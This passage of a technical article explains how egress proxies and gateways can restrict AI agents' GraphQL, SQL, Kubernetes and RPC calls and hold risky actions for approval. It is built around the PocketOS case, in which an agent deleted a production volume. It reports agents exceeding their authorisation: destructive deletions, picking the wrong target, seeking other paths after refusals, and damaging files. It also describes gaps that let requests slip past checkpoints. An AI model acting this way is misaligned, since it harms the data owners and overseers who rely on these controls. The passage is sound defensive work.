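POST /graphql HTTP/1.1
Host: api.github.com

{"operationName": "ReportBug",
 "query": "mutation ReportBug($input: CreateIssueInput!) {
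             report: createIssue(input: $input) { issue { number } }
           }",
 "variables": {"input": {"repositoryId": "<id>",
                         "title": "Login page fails"}}}
```

To apply a rule to it, the checkpoint takes these steps:

1. It holds the request back until it has the whole body, because the part that matters may come last. OpenShell buffers up to 65,536 bytes (64 KiB) of a GraphQL body by default, according to NVIDIA.
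2. It reads the JSON and parses the text in `query` by the grammar of GraphQL.
3. It selects the operation. The text may define several, and `operationName` tells the server which one to run. Here there is only one, and its type is mutation.
4. It finds the root fields. The word `report` is an *alias*, a label that the client chooses for the result, and the field that the server runs is `createIssue`. A client can also define a group of fields elsewhere in the text, called a *fragment*, and include it by name. The checkpoint has to replace each top-level fragment with the fields it contains.
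5. It compares the type and the root fields with the rules, then forwards the request or refuses it.

A rule has to parse the body to identify the operation reliably. A deny rule that searched the body for the word `volumeDelete` would refuse a bug report that mentioned the word. It could also miss a real deletion, because JSON and GraphQL both have several ways of writing the same content.

NVIDIA documents that OpenShell compares root fields with the rules, but not how it resolves aliases and fragments. A defender can check this by sending mutations with aliases and fragments to a test account and looking at which fields appear in the log.

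Wallarm, a vendor of API security products, points out that some servers also accept GraphQL in GET requests, with the operation in the URL. OpenShell's GraphQL rules cover both GET and POST. If a checkpoint reads only POST bodies, the defender should refuse GET requests on the GraphQL path.

### Why rules should use root fields

The client chose the name `ReportBug`, and the server would run the same mutation under another name or, if the text defines only one operation, without a name. Glama, a directory of MCP servers, shows the code of a Railway tool whose mutation has the same name as its root field, `volumeDelete`, but only because the tool's author chose that name. The request that deleted PocketOS's volume had no operation name.

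OpenShell can match operation names, and one of NVIDIA's samples denies every mutation whose name begins with `Admin`. That rule works only if the client gives its administrative mutations names with that prefix, which an agent that writes its own queries has no reason to do. In an allow rule, matching the name is harmless if the rule also lists the permitted root fields. Another sample requires both a name beginning with `Issue` and the root field `createIssue`, and the root field is what restricts the request.

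A mutation can contain several root fields, which the server runs one after another. The arguments are left out here:

```
mutation {
  addComment(...) { clientMutationId }
  closeIssue(...) { clientMutationId }
}
```

An allow rule must cover every root field in the operation. If one match were enough, a rule that allows `addComment` would also allow a request that adds a comment and closes an issue. A deny rule needs only one match, because otherwise adding a comment to a request would exempt it from a rule against closing issues. NVIDIA says OpenShell follows both principles. Its documentation describes the allow requirement in terms of the fields listed in a rule, so it's safest to list fields that the agent sends together in the same rule.

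Root fields describe mutations better than they describe queries, because a mutation's root field is the action, while a query's is only where the read begins. The client can go on from there to related data. Railway's `environment` query, for instance, leads to the environment's deployments, storage and variables, and customers keep database passwords in those variables. skills.sh's *Domain Management* (2026), a set of instructions for agents that manage domains at Railway, uses this query with `decryptVariables` set to false, which suggests that the same root field can return secrets in readable form. An agent that only manages domains doesn't need `environment`, so the defender can leave it off the list and permit narrower queries.

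Azure API Management, a gateway from Microsoft, allows finer rules. They use the form `/type/field`, so a rule can cover a single field deep inside a response. The gateway can remove that field from a query and forward the rest. It also limits how many levels of nested objects a query can request (six by default). The rules need more upkeep because the gateway must have a copy of the API's schema.

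### Deleting a volume under five policies

PocketOS had created its Railway token to add and remove custom domains. The table shows what five policies would do with four POST requests made to `/graphql/v2` with this token. Each column gives the root field of one request.

| Policy | `domains` (query) | `customDomainCreate` | `customDomainDelete` | `volumeDelete` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow the host | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted |
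| Allow POST on `/graphql/v2` | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted |
| OpenShell's `read-write` preset | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted |
| Queries only | Permitted | Refused | Refused | Refused |
| Domain operations only | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted | Refused |

The `read-write` preset is the most likely to mislead someone. On a REST endpoint it doesn't permit DELETE, so an administrator could reasonably expect it to block deletions on a GraphQL endpoint too. There it permits all queries and mutations, including deletions, because GraphQL has no separate operation type for deletion. GitHub compares mutations to the HTTP methods POST, PATCH and DELETE. On a GraphQL endpoint the `full` preset adds only subscriptions, so choosing `read-write` instead wouldn't protect any data.

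The `read-only` preset makes it easy to write a policy that allows only queries. Such a policy relies on the provider's promise that queries don't change anything. Railway's documentation describes them as having no side effects. This policy would suit an agent that reads deployment logs, but not one that has to add a domain.

The last policy permits what the token was for:

```
network_policies:
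  railway_domains:
    endpoints:
      - host: backboard.railway.com
        port: 443
        path: "/graphql/v2"
        protocol: graphql
        enforcement: enforce
        rules:
          - allow:
              operation_type: query
              fields: [domains, customDomain, customDomainAvailable]
          - allow:
              operation_type: mutation
              fields: [customDomainCreate, customDomainDelete]
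    binaries:
      - { path: /usr/bin/curl }
```

The proxy would have refused PocketOS's deletion because `volumeDelete` isn't on either list, so nobody would have had to foresee that an agent might delete a volume. The same policy refuses `projectDelete`, changes to variables and every mutation Railway adds later. The policy also doesn't depend on whether a deletion can be undone. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) announces the 48-hour recovery period, but Railway's *Manage Volumes with the Public API* describes the operation as permanent.

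The agent could still remove the wrong domain and take a customer's website offline, since the rule doesn't check which domain the request names.

Railway's documentation now gives the host as backboard.railway.com, but PocketOS's agent used backboard.railway.app, which is also the host in NVIDIA's suggested policy for Railway. If the agent's tools still use the old name, the proxy will block their calls unless the policy has a second endpoint for that host with the same rules. Adding the old host without a `protocol` field would also make the calls work, but it would permit every operation on that host.

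Someone checking the policy can't tell from a log of status codes alone whether a mutation succeeded. If the token lacks the right to perform an operation, Railway still returns the status code 200, which normally means success, and puts the error in the response body.

### The deny pattern `*Delete`

NVIDIA's suggested starting policy for Railway permits queries and reviewed deployment mutations, and denies `volumeDelete`, `projectDelete`, `*Delete` and `*Destroy`. With `*Delete` denied, the domain agent could add domains but not remove them. Railway's *Manage Domains with the Public API* lists deleting a custom domain among the API's operations, and jason-tan-swe's *Railway GraphQL Collection*, a copy of a Railway API collection, gives the root field as `customDomainDelete`. Adding that field to the agent's allow list would not help, because deny rules override allow rules in OpenShell.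 The defender would have to replace the pattern with the exact names of the operations to deny.

The pattern also misses destructive operations with other names, such as `deploymentRemove`, `deploymentStop` and `egressGatewayAssociationsClear` in the collection. Docs.rs' *railwayapp 5.7.0* lists the 44 mutation files in that version of Railway's command-line program. Seven of their names end in `Delete` and one in `Destroy`. The other 36 include `VolumeDetach`, `ServiceDisconnect` and `BucketCredentialsReset`, any of which could interrupt a running service.

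Some deletions don't use a mutation of their own. The instructions in *Domain Management* remove a domain through a general change to the environment's configuration. Patterns based on words for deletion wouldn't match this, and denying all configuration changes would block harmless ones too. Under the policy above, an agent following these instructions would be refused. The defender should then have the agent use `customDomainDelete` instead of permitting the general change.

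Patterns don't transfer between services. Railway puts the verb at the end of the name and GitHub puts it at the beginning, so `*Delete` on GitHub wouldn't match `deleteRef`, which deletes a branch or tag. The vocabulary also varies. NVIDIA suggests denying archiving at monday.com, `unpublish*` at the content platform Hygraph, and `bulkOperationRunMutation` at Shopify. The Shopify mutation runs another mutation, which the client supplies as an argument, so a rule on root fields can't check which mutation that is. Operations like this are best left off the allowlist, as is an MCP tool that runs any SQL statement.

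### REST and GraphQL on one host

GitHub offers REST and GraphQL at api.github.com, so a complete policy needs both kinds of rule. In OpenShell, the administrator writes two endpoints with the same host and port and uses the `path` field to separate them. This sample leaves out the host, port and enforcement lines, which are the same for both:

```
- path: "/**"
  protocol: rest
  rules:
    - allow: { method: POST, path: "/repos/acme/website/issues" }
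    - allow: { method: GET,  path: "/**" }
- path: "/graphql"
  protocol: graphql
  rules:
    - allow: { operation_type: mutation, fields: [createIssue] }
    - allow: { operation_type: query }
```

The REST rule lets the agent open issues only in acme/website, while the GraphQL rule lets it open issues in any repository the token allows, because the repository is in the arguments. If the agent's tools can do the whole job through REST, it's simpler to leave out the GraphQL endpoint and refuse POST on `/graphql`. This isn't always practical. For example, NVIDIA's sample includes GraphQL rules for `gh`, GitHub's command-line program.

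GraphQL rules also take slightly more work to install. OpenShell's command for adding a single endpoint to a running sandbox doesn't accept them, so the administrator has to edit and reload the full policy.

### Requests that the checkpoint can't classify

A checkpoint that parses GraphQL correctly will still receive some requests it can't match to a rule. For example, the server may have stored an operation as a persisted query. The client then sends a hash (a fingerprint computed from the operation's text) or an ID instead of the operation itself. Clients can also send several operations in one body, use an unfamiliar content type, or send more data than the checkpoint buffers.

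Products handle these requests very differently. In MuleSoft's *GraphQL Access Control Policy*, the administrator writes `permit` and `forbid` rules for a gateway that checks GraphQL requests. The table compares this policy with OpenShell's GraphQL rules and with Claw Patrol, which has no GraphQL parser but whose HTTP rules can read fields in a JSON body.

| Case | OpenShell | Claw Patrol | MuleSoft |
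|---|---|---|---|
| No rule matches | Refused | Forwarded | Refused |
| Persisted query | Refused unless the administrator has registered it | No special handling | Forwarded without a check |
| POST with another content type | Not specified | No JSON fields for rules to read | Forwarded without a check |
| Size limit | 64 KiB, adjustable | 1 MiB, fixed | 1 MB, adjustable on self-managed gateways |
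| Body over the limit | Not specified | Refused if a rule that reads the body applies | Not specified |

**Persisted queries.** OpenShell refuses a request that contains only a hash or ID unless the administrator has set `persisted_queries` to `allow_registered` and added an entry for that hash or ID. The entry gives the operation's type and can give its name and root fields. OpenShell relies on this description, so it has to be accurate. Registering a hash is safer than registering an ID, because a provider might change the text behind an ID, while changed text would have a different hash. Setting the client to send the full text, if it has that option, avoids the need for the registry.

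**Batches.** OpenShell refuses a whole batch if any operation in it is malformed, forbidden or unregistered. The agent then has to resend the permitted operations separately, which is a small inconvenience. Removing only the forbidden operations could cause more trouble if the remaining ones depended on them.

MuleSoft's gateway has a related weakness, because its rules can use only the first of an operation's root fields. A rule that permits `addComment` would also admit a mutation with `addComment` first and `closeIssue` second. The rules can also search the raw text of the query, but that has the drawbacks described above.

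**Oversized bodies.** Claw Patrol forwards a large request in full if a rule permits it, but its rules can use only the first 1 MiB of the body. If the body is larger and the gateway reaches a rule that reads it, the gateway refuses the request without evaluating the rule. Rules that read only the method or the credential still work.

This behaviour is safe, but it can cause unexpected refusals. Suppose a defender adds a deny rule for any body that contains "BEGIN PRIVATE KEY". Every upload over 1 MiB that reaches this rule will fail, even if it's a harmless picture. The defender can avoid this by giving the upload path its own allow rule with a higher priority, but the gateway then won't check those uploads for keys.

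A limit of 64 KiB is ample for most GraphQL requests, but it may be too small for an agent that commits code through GitHub's GraphQL API, since the mutation contains the files. NVIDIA's manual doesn't specify what happens to a larger body, so the defender should send one containing a forbidden mutation that would change only test data, and confirm that OpenShell refuses it. Microsoft documents that Azure API Management refuses any GraphQL request that doesn't fit the schema or exceeds the configured size, which can be at most 100 KB.

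Claw Patrol is strict about large bodies but permits any request that no rule matches. To deny unmatched requests instead, the administrator gives each endpoint a low-priority rule that denies everything. Connections outside the configured endpoints pass through unchanged, so Claw Patrol also needs a separate host rule that blocks all other destinations.

GraphQL subscriptions often use a WebSocket connection. OpenShell can read GraphQL messages on such a connection and apply the same rules to them, if another rule allows the connection to open. For these connections, NVIDIA advises using GraphQL rules in place of the general rule for WebSocket text messages. A policy change doesn't interrupt a WebSocket connection that is already open, so someone who tightens the rules during an incident may need to restart the agent.

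### Gateways that protect servers

MuleSoft's policy, Azure API Management and Wallarm's product protect a company's API from the clients that call it. Someone securing an agent must instead protect many outside services from one client, so some defaults that make sense for a server are wrong for an agent.

Persisted queries are the clearest example. A company that runs its own GraphQL server can decide which operations to store there. If it accepts only queries that its developers have reviewed, it can reasonably forward them without a second check. But the agent's defender doesn't control what Railway or GitHub has stored. Unfamiliar content types are similar. The owner of a server knows which types the server accepts, but the defender would have to find this out for every service the agent uses.

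A mistaken refusal also does less harm at an egress proxy than at a company's API gateway. If the gateway turns away a valid request, the company may lose a customer's order. If the proxy does, the agent gets an error and can try a simpler request, or a person can add a rule. For an agent with valuable credentials, the proxy should therefore refuse anything it can't read or classify (*fail closed*). A team can still use a server-side gateway for agents that call the company's own API, because the team knows that API's schema and stored operations.

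### When the checkpoint and the server disagree

Every rule on a request body is reliable only if the server interprets the body as the checkpoint did. Otherwise, the checkpoint may approve one operation and the server may run another. This can happen without an attack, because the two programs may follow different versions of a standard or handle an unclear case differently.

According to MuleSoft's documentation, for example, its gateway evaluates the first operation if a document defines several and the request doesn't name one. The GraphQL specification requires the server to reject such a request, so the gateway's choice does no harm if the server follows the specification. Otherwise, the rules may have checked an operation that the server never runs.

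The remedy is to refuse ambiguous requests instead of guessing what the server will do. For GraphQL, the checkpoint should accept a request only if it supports the content type and the body is a single valid JSON object with no repeated keys. The request must also contain exactly one operation, unless it names the one to run. If the body is compressed, the checkpoint must decompress it before applying any rule, or refuse it. These limits rarely reject requests from ordinary client libraries. A checkpoint can also rebuild the request from what it parsed and forward that version, which removes anything it didn't parse, but a mistake in rebuilding can alter a legitimate request.

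A checkpoint that also checks requests against a schema can refuse fields that the API doesn't have. However, Railway adds fields and types without changing its version number, so a checkpoint with last month's schema would refuse a new field until someone updated the schema. That delay is welcome for new mutations, since someone should review them before the checkpoint allows them.

If an agent always sends the same few queries, the defender can write an even stricter rule that allows only the exact text of those queries. Claw Patrol could do this without a GraphQL parser by comparing `http.body_json.query` with the permitted texts. This doesn't suit an agent that writes its own queries, because even an extra space would cause a refusal.

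### SQL statements

An agent with a database connection needs operation-level rules at least as much as one with a web API. *Claw Patrol*, the May 2026 post in which the software company Deno introduced the gateway, describes agents that sort alerts, query logs and undo faulty releases at the company. An agent with such access could drop a table of users in a single tool call. HTTP rules don't help here because PostgreSQL has its own protocol, as AI Engineer (2026) notes in a write-up of a talk about Claw Patrol. OpenShell's SQL setting only logs violations, and NVIDIA doesn't recommend it yet.

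Claw Patrol extracts three things from each statement: the first verb, the tables and the functions. This statement would give `select`, the table `bookings` and the function `count`:

```
SELECT count(*) FROM bookings WHERE city = 'Leeds'
```

One sample policy for a PostgreSQL database denies verbs that change the database's structure or permissions, such as `drop`, `alter` and `grant`. It permits `select` and a few other verbs that read data, holds `insert`, `update` and `delete` for a person's approval, and denies every verb it doesn't list. The gateway reports a denial as an ordinary database error, so the session stays open and the agent can send another statement.

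Permitting `select` doesn't limit the agent to reading, because a SELECT can call functions. PostgreSQL's `nextval` advances a counter, and `pg_terminate_backend` disconnects another user. A company can also store its own functions, so `SELECT cancel_booking(17)` might cancel a customer's reservation. Even without a function, `SELECT ... FOR UPDATE` locks the rows it returns and can make other programs wait. The sample policy also denies functions whose names begin with `dblink_`, which let the database server connect to another database. An egress proxy that monitors only the agent wouldn't detect that connection.

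For functions, too, a list of permitted names is safer than a list of banned ones:

```
rule "booking-reads" {
  endpoint  = postgres.bookings
  condition = <<-CEL
    sql.verb == 'select'
    && sql.functions.all(f, f in ['count', 'sum', 'avg'])
  CEL
  verdict   = "allow"
}

rule "booking-default" {
  endpoint = postgres.bookings
  priority = -100
  verdict  = "deny"
}
```

Claw Patrol's conditions are written in CEL, whose `all` test requires every function in the statement to be on the list. This serves the same purpose as requiring an allow rule to cover every root field. The test also passes when the gateway extracts no functions, so a function it failed to extract would not cause a refusal.

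Claw Patrol describes its extraction as "best-effort". The gateway takes only the first verb in a statement, which can contain several. It also converts table names to lower case before comparing them, so a deny rule that names the table `Users` never matches, and the log would contain no sign of this.

The database's permissions are the more reliable limit, because the database interprets every statement exactly as it will run it. An account that can only read the `bookings` table can't delete from it, however the agent writes the statement. If the account also can't run sensitive functions, most of the side effects above are impossible. Claw Patrol's sample for ClickHouse, a database for analysing large amounts of data, combines the two methods. Its rules permit only reading verbs, and the agent logs in as `agent_readonly`. The gateway adds controls that database permissions don't offer,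 such as requiring a person's approval for some statements.

### Kubernetes commands

The method and path of a Kubernetes request identify the operation, so there is no need to parse the body. Writing a pattern for the raw path is awkward, though, because the same verb and resource can appear in many paths. Claw Patrol converts the method and path into a verb, a resource, a namespace (a named section of the cluster) and an object name. A GET request for one pod becomes `get` on `pods`, and one for all pods becomes `list` on `pods`.

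In Claw Patrol's sample policy, an agent can read most objects but not Secrets, and it can create and delete only pods whose names begin with `debug-`. Claw Patrol checks rules in order of priority and applies the first one that matches, so the rule against reading Secrets has a priority of 1000. Without that priority, the general rule for reads could come first and permit the request.

The resources `pods/exec` and `pods/attach` let a client run commands or connect to a program inside a container, and the rules can't be used to check what the client types after that. The sample policy therefore blocks interactive sessions. An allow rule that names both the resources and the verb is safer than one that permits `get` on everything, because subresources like `pods/exec` do more than return data.

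The other is creating a pod, where the request body describes which program the pod runs and which data it can use. Claw Patrol's Kubernetes rules use only the URL and the method, so a rule that permits any pod whose name starts with `debug-` doesn't check the pod's contents. The cluster's own admission controls, which inspect new objects before accepting them, have to limit those contents.

### JSON-RPC calls

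JSON-RPC is easier to match than GraphQL, because the body names one function in a field called `method`. Claw Patrol's manual doesn't include a JSON-RPC example, but its HTTP rules can read fields in a JSON body, so a policy for an internal invoice service could look like this:

```
rule "invoice-reads" {
  endpoint  = http.invoices
  condition = <<-CEL
    http.method == 'POST'
    && http.path == '/rpc'
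    && http.body_json.method in ['getInvoice', 'listInvoices']
  CEL
  verdict   = "allow"
}

rule "invoice-default" {
  endpoint = http.invoices
  priority = -100
  verdict  = "deny"
}
```

Here `http.method` is the HTTP method and `http.body_json.method` is the function. The second rule refuses all other functions, including any that the service adds later. A batch is a JSON list, which has no `method` field of its own, so it shouldn't match the first rule. A test with two permitted calls in one body will show whether the gateway refuses batches.

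For MCP, the rule also has to check the tool's name, because every tool call has the same function, `tools/call`. The condition can compare `http.body_json.params.name` with a list of permitted tools. Separate rules must then permit the other messages that the client needs, such as `tools/list`, which retrieves the server's list of tools.

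## Limiting the target of an operation and asking for approval

A rule that identifies the operation correctly can still permit a disastrous call. Railway's API uses the same mutation, with different identifiers, to delete a volume from a preview environment (a temporary copy for trying out a change) and to delete the production volume. A rule that permits refunds permits a refund of any size.

On 13 April 2026, a Railway user's database wouldn't start because two volumes were mounted at the same location. According to the user's post, *Postgress volume lost*, the user tried to fix the conflict by deleting one of them but chose the one that held the production data. The post doesn't mention an agent. `volumeDelete` was the right mutation for this repair, so a rule that allowed the repair would also have allowed the mistake. The two requests would have differed only in a long identifier.

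### Rules on identifiers and amounts

A rule on arguments also checks the values that a request passes to the operation. The simplest version is a list of permitted identifiers. In a REST API the identifier is usually in the path, so a path pattern is enough. In GraphQL it can be in the text of the operation or in the separate `variables` field. The rule therefore has to fix the text and leave only the variable open, which Claw Patrol's conditions make possible:

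```
rule "delete-preview-volume" {
  endpoint  = http.railway
  condition = <<-CEL
    http.method == 'POST' && http.path == '/graphql/v2'
    && http.body_json.query ==
       'mutation($id: String!) { volumeDelete(volumeId: $id) }'
    && http.body_json.variables.id in ['<preview-1>', '<preview-2>']
  CEL
  verdict   = "allow"
}
```

With a low-priority rule that denies everything else, the gateway refuses any other volume and any other wording of the mutation.

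If a rule matches a name prefix, the list doesn't have to be updated for every new object. For example, the Kubernetes policy lets an agent delete only pods whose names begin with `debug-`. This is reliable only if objects are named correctly and the agent can't rename them. A prefix rule wouldn't have helped at Railway, where the lost volume was called `postgres-volume-vnwG`.

A rule that limits an amount needs a numerical condition. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* gives an example for AgentCore, Amazon's tool gateway, whose rules are written in a policy language called Cedar. The rule is supposed to let only the user John issue refunds, of $500 or less, but its condition is `context.input.amount < 500`, so the gateway would refuse a refund of exactly $500. That mistake is harmless, but a mistake about units could do more harm. If the rule's author wrote the limit in dollars and the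 service counts in cents, or the other way round, the limit would be wrong by a factor of 100.

The rule should also require an amount, because some payment services refund the whole charge if the request omits it, and the rule should reject negative amounts. An early version of *Concordat* (2026), a library for coordinating several agents, accepted them, and an agent that handed over a negative share of its budget ended up with more than it started with.

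### How a checkpoint can tell production from preview

Someone has to compile the list of identifiers and keep it current. For a few long-lived objects, a person can copy the identifiers from the provider's dashboard. Preview volumes may be created and deleted every day, so the checkpoint needs to look up a volume's environment when the request arrives.

Many policy engines can't do this alone. According to AWS, an AgentCore rule can use only the call's own input as context, which for a deletion might be just an identifier. HKU SPACE AI Hub's *Secure AI agents with Policy and Lambda interceptors in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026) explains that the gateway can run an interceptor, a program that adds facts to the request before the gateway evaluates the policy. An interceptor could look up in Railway which environment a volume belongs to and add `environment: production` to the request, so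 that a rule can refuse it. The interceptor needs its own read-only access to the provider, and the gateway should refuse the request if the lookup fails.

Microsoft's egress proxy can call an outside service to decide on a request, but the service receives only the host, path, method and selected headers, according to Microsoft's *Make dynamic egress decisions with a webhook*. The service could therefore look up a repository named in the path, but not a volume named in a GraphQL body. The proxy can also reuse a decision for a set time. By default, it does so only for requests with the same path. If an administrator removes that condition, an approval for one object would also cover the others on that host.

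A rule can also use the session's history. In an example from AWS, an agent may transfer money only to an account that a balance lookup returned within the past hour. This prevents transfers to an account number the agent made up, but the agent can still look up the wrong account and pay it.

These lookups are unnecessary if the provider offers a token limited to the preview environment, because the provider already knows which environment each volume belongs to.

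### Rates and running totals

A limit on each request should be paired with a limit on the total, because many small actions can add up to a large one. For example, an agent that may refund up to $50 per order could refund $50,000 across 1,000 orders.

Circle, which issues the digital dollar USDC, lets customers cap spending from an agent's wallet. Its example sets limits of $100 per transfer, $500 a day, $2,000 a week and $5,000 a month. Customers can also list the permitted recipients.

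A gateway can keep similar totals for other tools. According to InfoQ (2026), AWS's policy language Dogwood can check whether something has happened within a period, how often, with how many different values, and what the total is. Counting different values is useful for messages, because emailing twenty different customers could be a data breach, while sending the same number of emails to one customer is a nuisance.

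InfoQ also relays a warning from AWS about simultaneous requests. Suppose the limit is $5,000 and an agent sends three transfers of $2,000 at once. If the rule counts only completed transfers, the total is still zero when it checks each one, and $6,000 leaves the account. The rule has to count requests as they arrive. A transfer that later fails may then use up part of the allowance, which is an acceptable drawback.

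The defender also has to decide whose actions count toward the same total. Dogwood rules apply within a policy session (AWS's term for a sequence of related calls), so a new session could start a new total. It is therefore safer to have the payment provider enforce a limit on the company's spending. If one agent hands work to another, *Concordat* deducts the second agent's allowance from the first agent's, so they can't both spend the same money.

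Rate limits do little against a single catastrophic request. PocketOS's agent needed only one.

### Permissions on resources

Each of these rules applies to one tool or API, so a calendar that an agent can reach in two ways needs two sets of rules. *AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) attaches permissions to the resource instead. A permission consists of an action, such as read or create, and a place in a hierarchy, such as June 2026 in a calendar. Permission for a year covers its months and days.

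In AC4A, a developer writes a function for each API that takes the name and arguments of a call and returns the permissions the call needs. AC4A subtracts the permissions the user has granted and allows the call only if none remain. If an agent with access to June requests events from June and July, the permission for July remains and the call fails.

Sharma and Grossman demonstrated this with an agent that could delete old games of tic-tac-toe and another that planned a trip. The second went through these steps:

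| Call | Permission the user had granted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Read the calendar for June 2026 | None | Refused |
| Read the calendar for June 2026 | Read June 2026 | Permitted |
| Read the calendar for July 2026 | Read June 2026 | Refused |
| Add an event on 29 June | Read June 2026 | Refused |
| Book flight DL 1847 | Read all flights | Refused |
| Book flight DL 1847 | Create a booking on that flight | Permitted |
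| Read the credit card details | None for the card | Refused |

The same permissions limited an agent that used a browser. AC4A covered the parts of the page that the agent had no permission for, such as the calendar grid or the save button, before the agent could read them.

These demonstrations show that the mechanism works on chosen examples. Sharma and Grossman didn't measure how often it blocks legitimate work or how well it withstands attacks. They consider maintaining the mappings the main practical limitation. On web pages, any element the mapping doesn't cover stays visible, so a redesign could expose something that AC4A used to hide.

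The sample code for APIs has a similar weakness. The tic-tac-toe function treats a call as a write if its name contains "delete" and as a read otherwise. If the developer added a call named `clear_history`, an agent with permission to read all games could run it. The function should deny unknown calls by requiring a permission that nobody has granted.

AC4A can't yet express a condition such as "checkout under $200". Its permissions also last until someone removes them, so an agent given write access to move a meeting could later delete another meeting on the same day.

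### A ceiling set by the owner of the data

A company with many agents also has to decide who may write the rules. The team that builds an agent knows what it needs but may not know which records are sensitive. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (Akidau et al., 2026), by engineers at the data company Redpanda, proposes Millstone, which uses two policies. The owner of the data writes one that limits what any agent may do, and the agent's team can write another that only tightens those limits. If the owner permits refunds up to $500, the team can lower its agent's limit to $50, but a limit of $1,000 would have no effect.

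In Out-of-Band Policy Enforcement (OBPE), a program translates each tool call into an action, a resource and the fields involved. Each call is denied by default, and only the owner's policy can make it eligible. Either policy can then refuse it or hold it for a decision. OBPE can also narrow a search before it reaches the service and remove records or fields from the response.

The researchers tested a simplified version on 71 tasks in simulated copies of Jira and ServiceNow, two systems for tracking work and support requests. Four models from Anthropic and OpenAI attempted the tasks, for a total of 3,621 trials across all the configurations. The main comparison gave every agent six written rules about handling data, and added OBPE in half of the cases:

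| Outcome | Written rules | Written rules and OBPE |
|---|---|---|
| Protected data reached the agent | 52.1% | 0% |
| The final answer contained an exact protected value | 3.7% | 0.2% |
| The agent made a forbidden change | 5.5% | 0% |
| At least one of these failures | 57.6% | 0.2% |
| The agent completed the request | 79.1% | 60.9% |
| The agent completed the permitted work safely | 22.0% | 58.9% |

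Some scenarios had more variants than others. With each scenario weighted equally, OBPE reduced failures by 41.2 percentage points, or 40.5 after excluding 116 trials affected by a fault in the simulated services.

Completed requests fell partly because the policy was supposed to refuse ten of the tasks and hold two. Only five tasks should have passed through unchanged, so the study can't show how often OBPE would obstruct ordinary work. The evidence is stronger that OBPE protects data than that it limits changes, because the agents rarely made forbidden changes even without it. The tests didn't cover running totals or resuming a call after approval.

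Removing a value didn't always keep it secret. In the two remaining failures in the main comparison, agents worked out an email address from a person's name and the company's usual format. In another trial, an agent learned something about hidden values from the number of records that matched its searches. OBPE also can't correct a ceiling that an owner sets too high.

### Holding a request for a decision

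For some requests, no fixed rule gives the right answer. A refund of $400 may be generous or fraudulent, depending on the customer's history. The checkpoint can hold such a request until a person or a second model decides. A policy for an invented payment service that counts in cents could permit refunds up to $50 and hold those between $50 and $500:

```
rule "small-refunds" {
  endpoint  = http.payments
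  condition = <<-CEL
    http.method == 'POST' && http.path == '/v1/refunds'
    && http.body_json.amount > 0 && http.body_json.amount <= 5000
  CEL
  verdict   = "allow"
}

rule "medium-refunds" {
  endpoint  = http.payments
  condition = <<-CEL
    http.method == 'POST' && http.path == '/v1/refunds'
    && http.body_json.amount > 5000 && http.body_json.amount <= 50000
  CEL
  approve   = [human_approver.support-lead]
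}
```

A default deny rule refuses anything larger without troubling anyone. Claw Patrol can also ask a model before it asks a person. In its sample policy for an agent that answers support tickets, this happens:

1. The agent sends a reply to a customer. The gateway pauses the request before contacting the ticket system.
2. A model compares the reply with a written policy, which forbids offensive content and impersonation, among other things. If the model refuses, the gateway rejects the request and no person hears about it.
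3. If the model agrees, the request appears on a dashboard and in a Slack channel, where a member of the support team has 90 seconds to approve or deny it.
4. The gateway forwards the reply only if both agree. It treats a timeout as a refusal.

Claw Patrol recommends that the agent wait up to 240 seconds for an answer. If the agent stopped waiting after 60 seconds, the gateway would cancel the request while the reviewer was still reading. The time limits of scripts and command-line programs also need to be longer than 90 seconds.

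A ninety-second wait for approval suits a team that watches the channel, but an agent working overnight would find every held request refused. One alternative is to record the approval separately and let the agent carry on with other work. In an example from AWS, an agent may sell shares only if someone approved a sale of the same stock and the same number of shares within the past hour. The rule doesn't mark the approval as used, so it appears to permit a second identical sale within the hour. *Trident* (2026), a design for securing agents, avoids this by making each approval valid for a single use on one exact call.

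*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, points out that agents are designed to look for another path after someone denies a request. Repeated refusals are therefore a reason to stop the agent.

### Approval fatigue

People who receive many approval requests stop reading them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those prompts are probably harmless, so Anthropic ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. One prompt during a coding session showed a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. A model that reviewed the same commands blocked 89% of them.

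The testers weren't working on their own projects and risked nothing, so they may have been less careful than an engineer in charge of a production database. Anthropic also had a product to promote. But neither fact easily explains the decline over a session, and *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) found something similar in real work. Across 11,429 reviews of agents' code by 400 people, the approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points as reviewers gained experience, while their comments on specific lines fell by 22%. The approval rate for code written by people fell in the same projects over the same period.

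A second model can review actions without the fatigue that affects people, but it also makes mistakes. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a reviewer that receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's explanations, which could lead it to a bad decision. It blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had exceeded what the user authorised. In most of the missed cases, it identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had approved the action.

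One mistake the reviewer is meant to block is choosing the wrong target. In one case, a user asked an agent to "cancel my job", and the agent picked the job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to someone else. The reviewer can treat this as unauthorised because the user never named that job. However, it doesn't read tool results, so a rule on arguments is needed to check whether an identifier came from a lookup or the agent made it up.

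Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems, but the numbers are a reason to keep those reviews rare. If fixed rules decide nearly everything and a model screens the rest, a person might review three requests a day instead of 300.

### What the reviewer needs to see

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging files. User review played a part in 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had switched approval prompts off or approved everything automatically, and in 31 the prompt didn't give enough information. For example, a prompt might show the command `python3 setup.py` but not what the script would do to the files.

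An API request has the same problem. The user who lost the volume in April had chosen it on purpose, and would probably have approved a prompt that showed only `volumeDelete` and an identifier. A more useful prompt would look like this:

```
Action:         Delete a volume
Volume:         postgres-volume-vnwG (8b5062ae-...)
Environment:    production
Last written:   2 minutes ago
Latest backup:  none outside this volume
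Can be undone:  no
```

Apart from the volume's name and identifier, the details are invented. The line about the last write might have stopped the user, since an unused volume shouldn't be receiving data. The gateway should get these facts from the provider rather than the agent, because the agent's description may contain the same mistake as its request. PocketOS's agent believed that its deletion would affect only staging, so a prompt in the agent's own words would have repeated that error to the reviewer.

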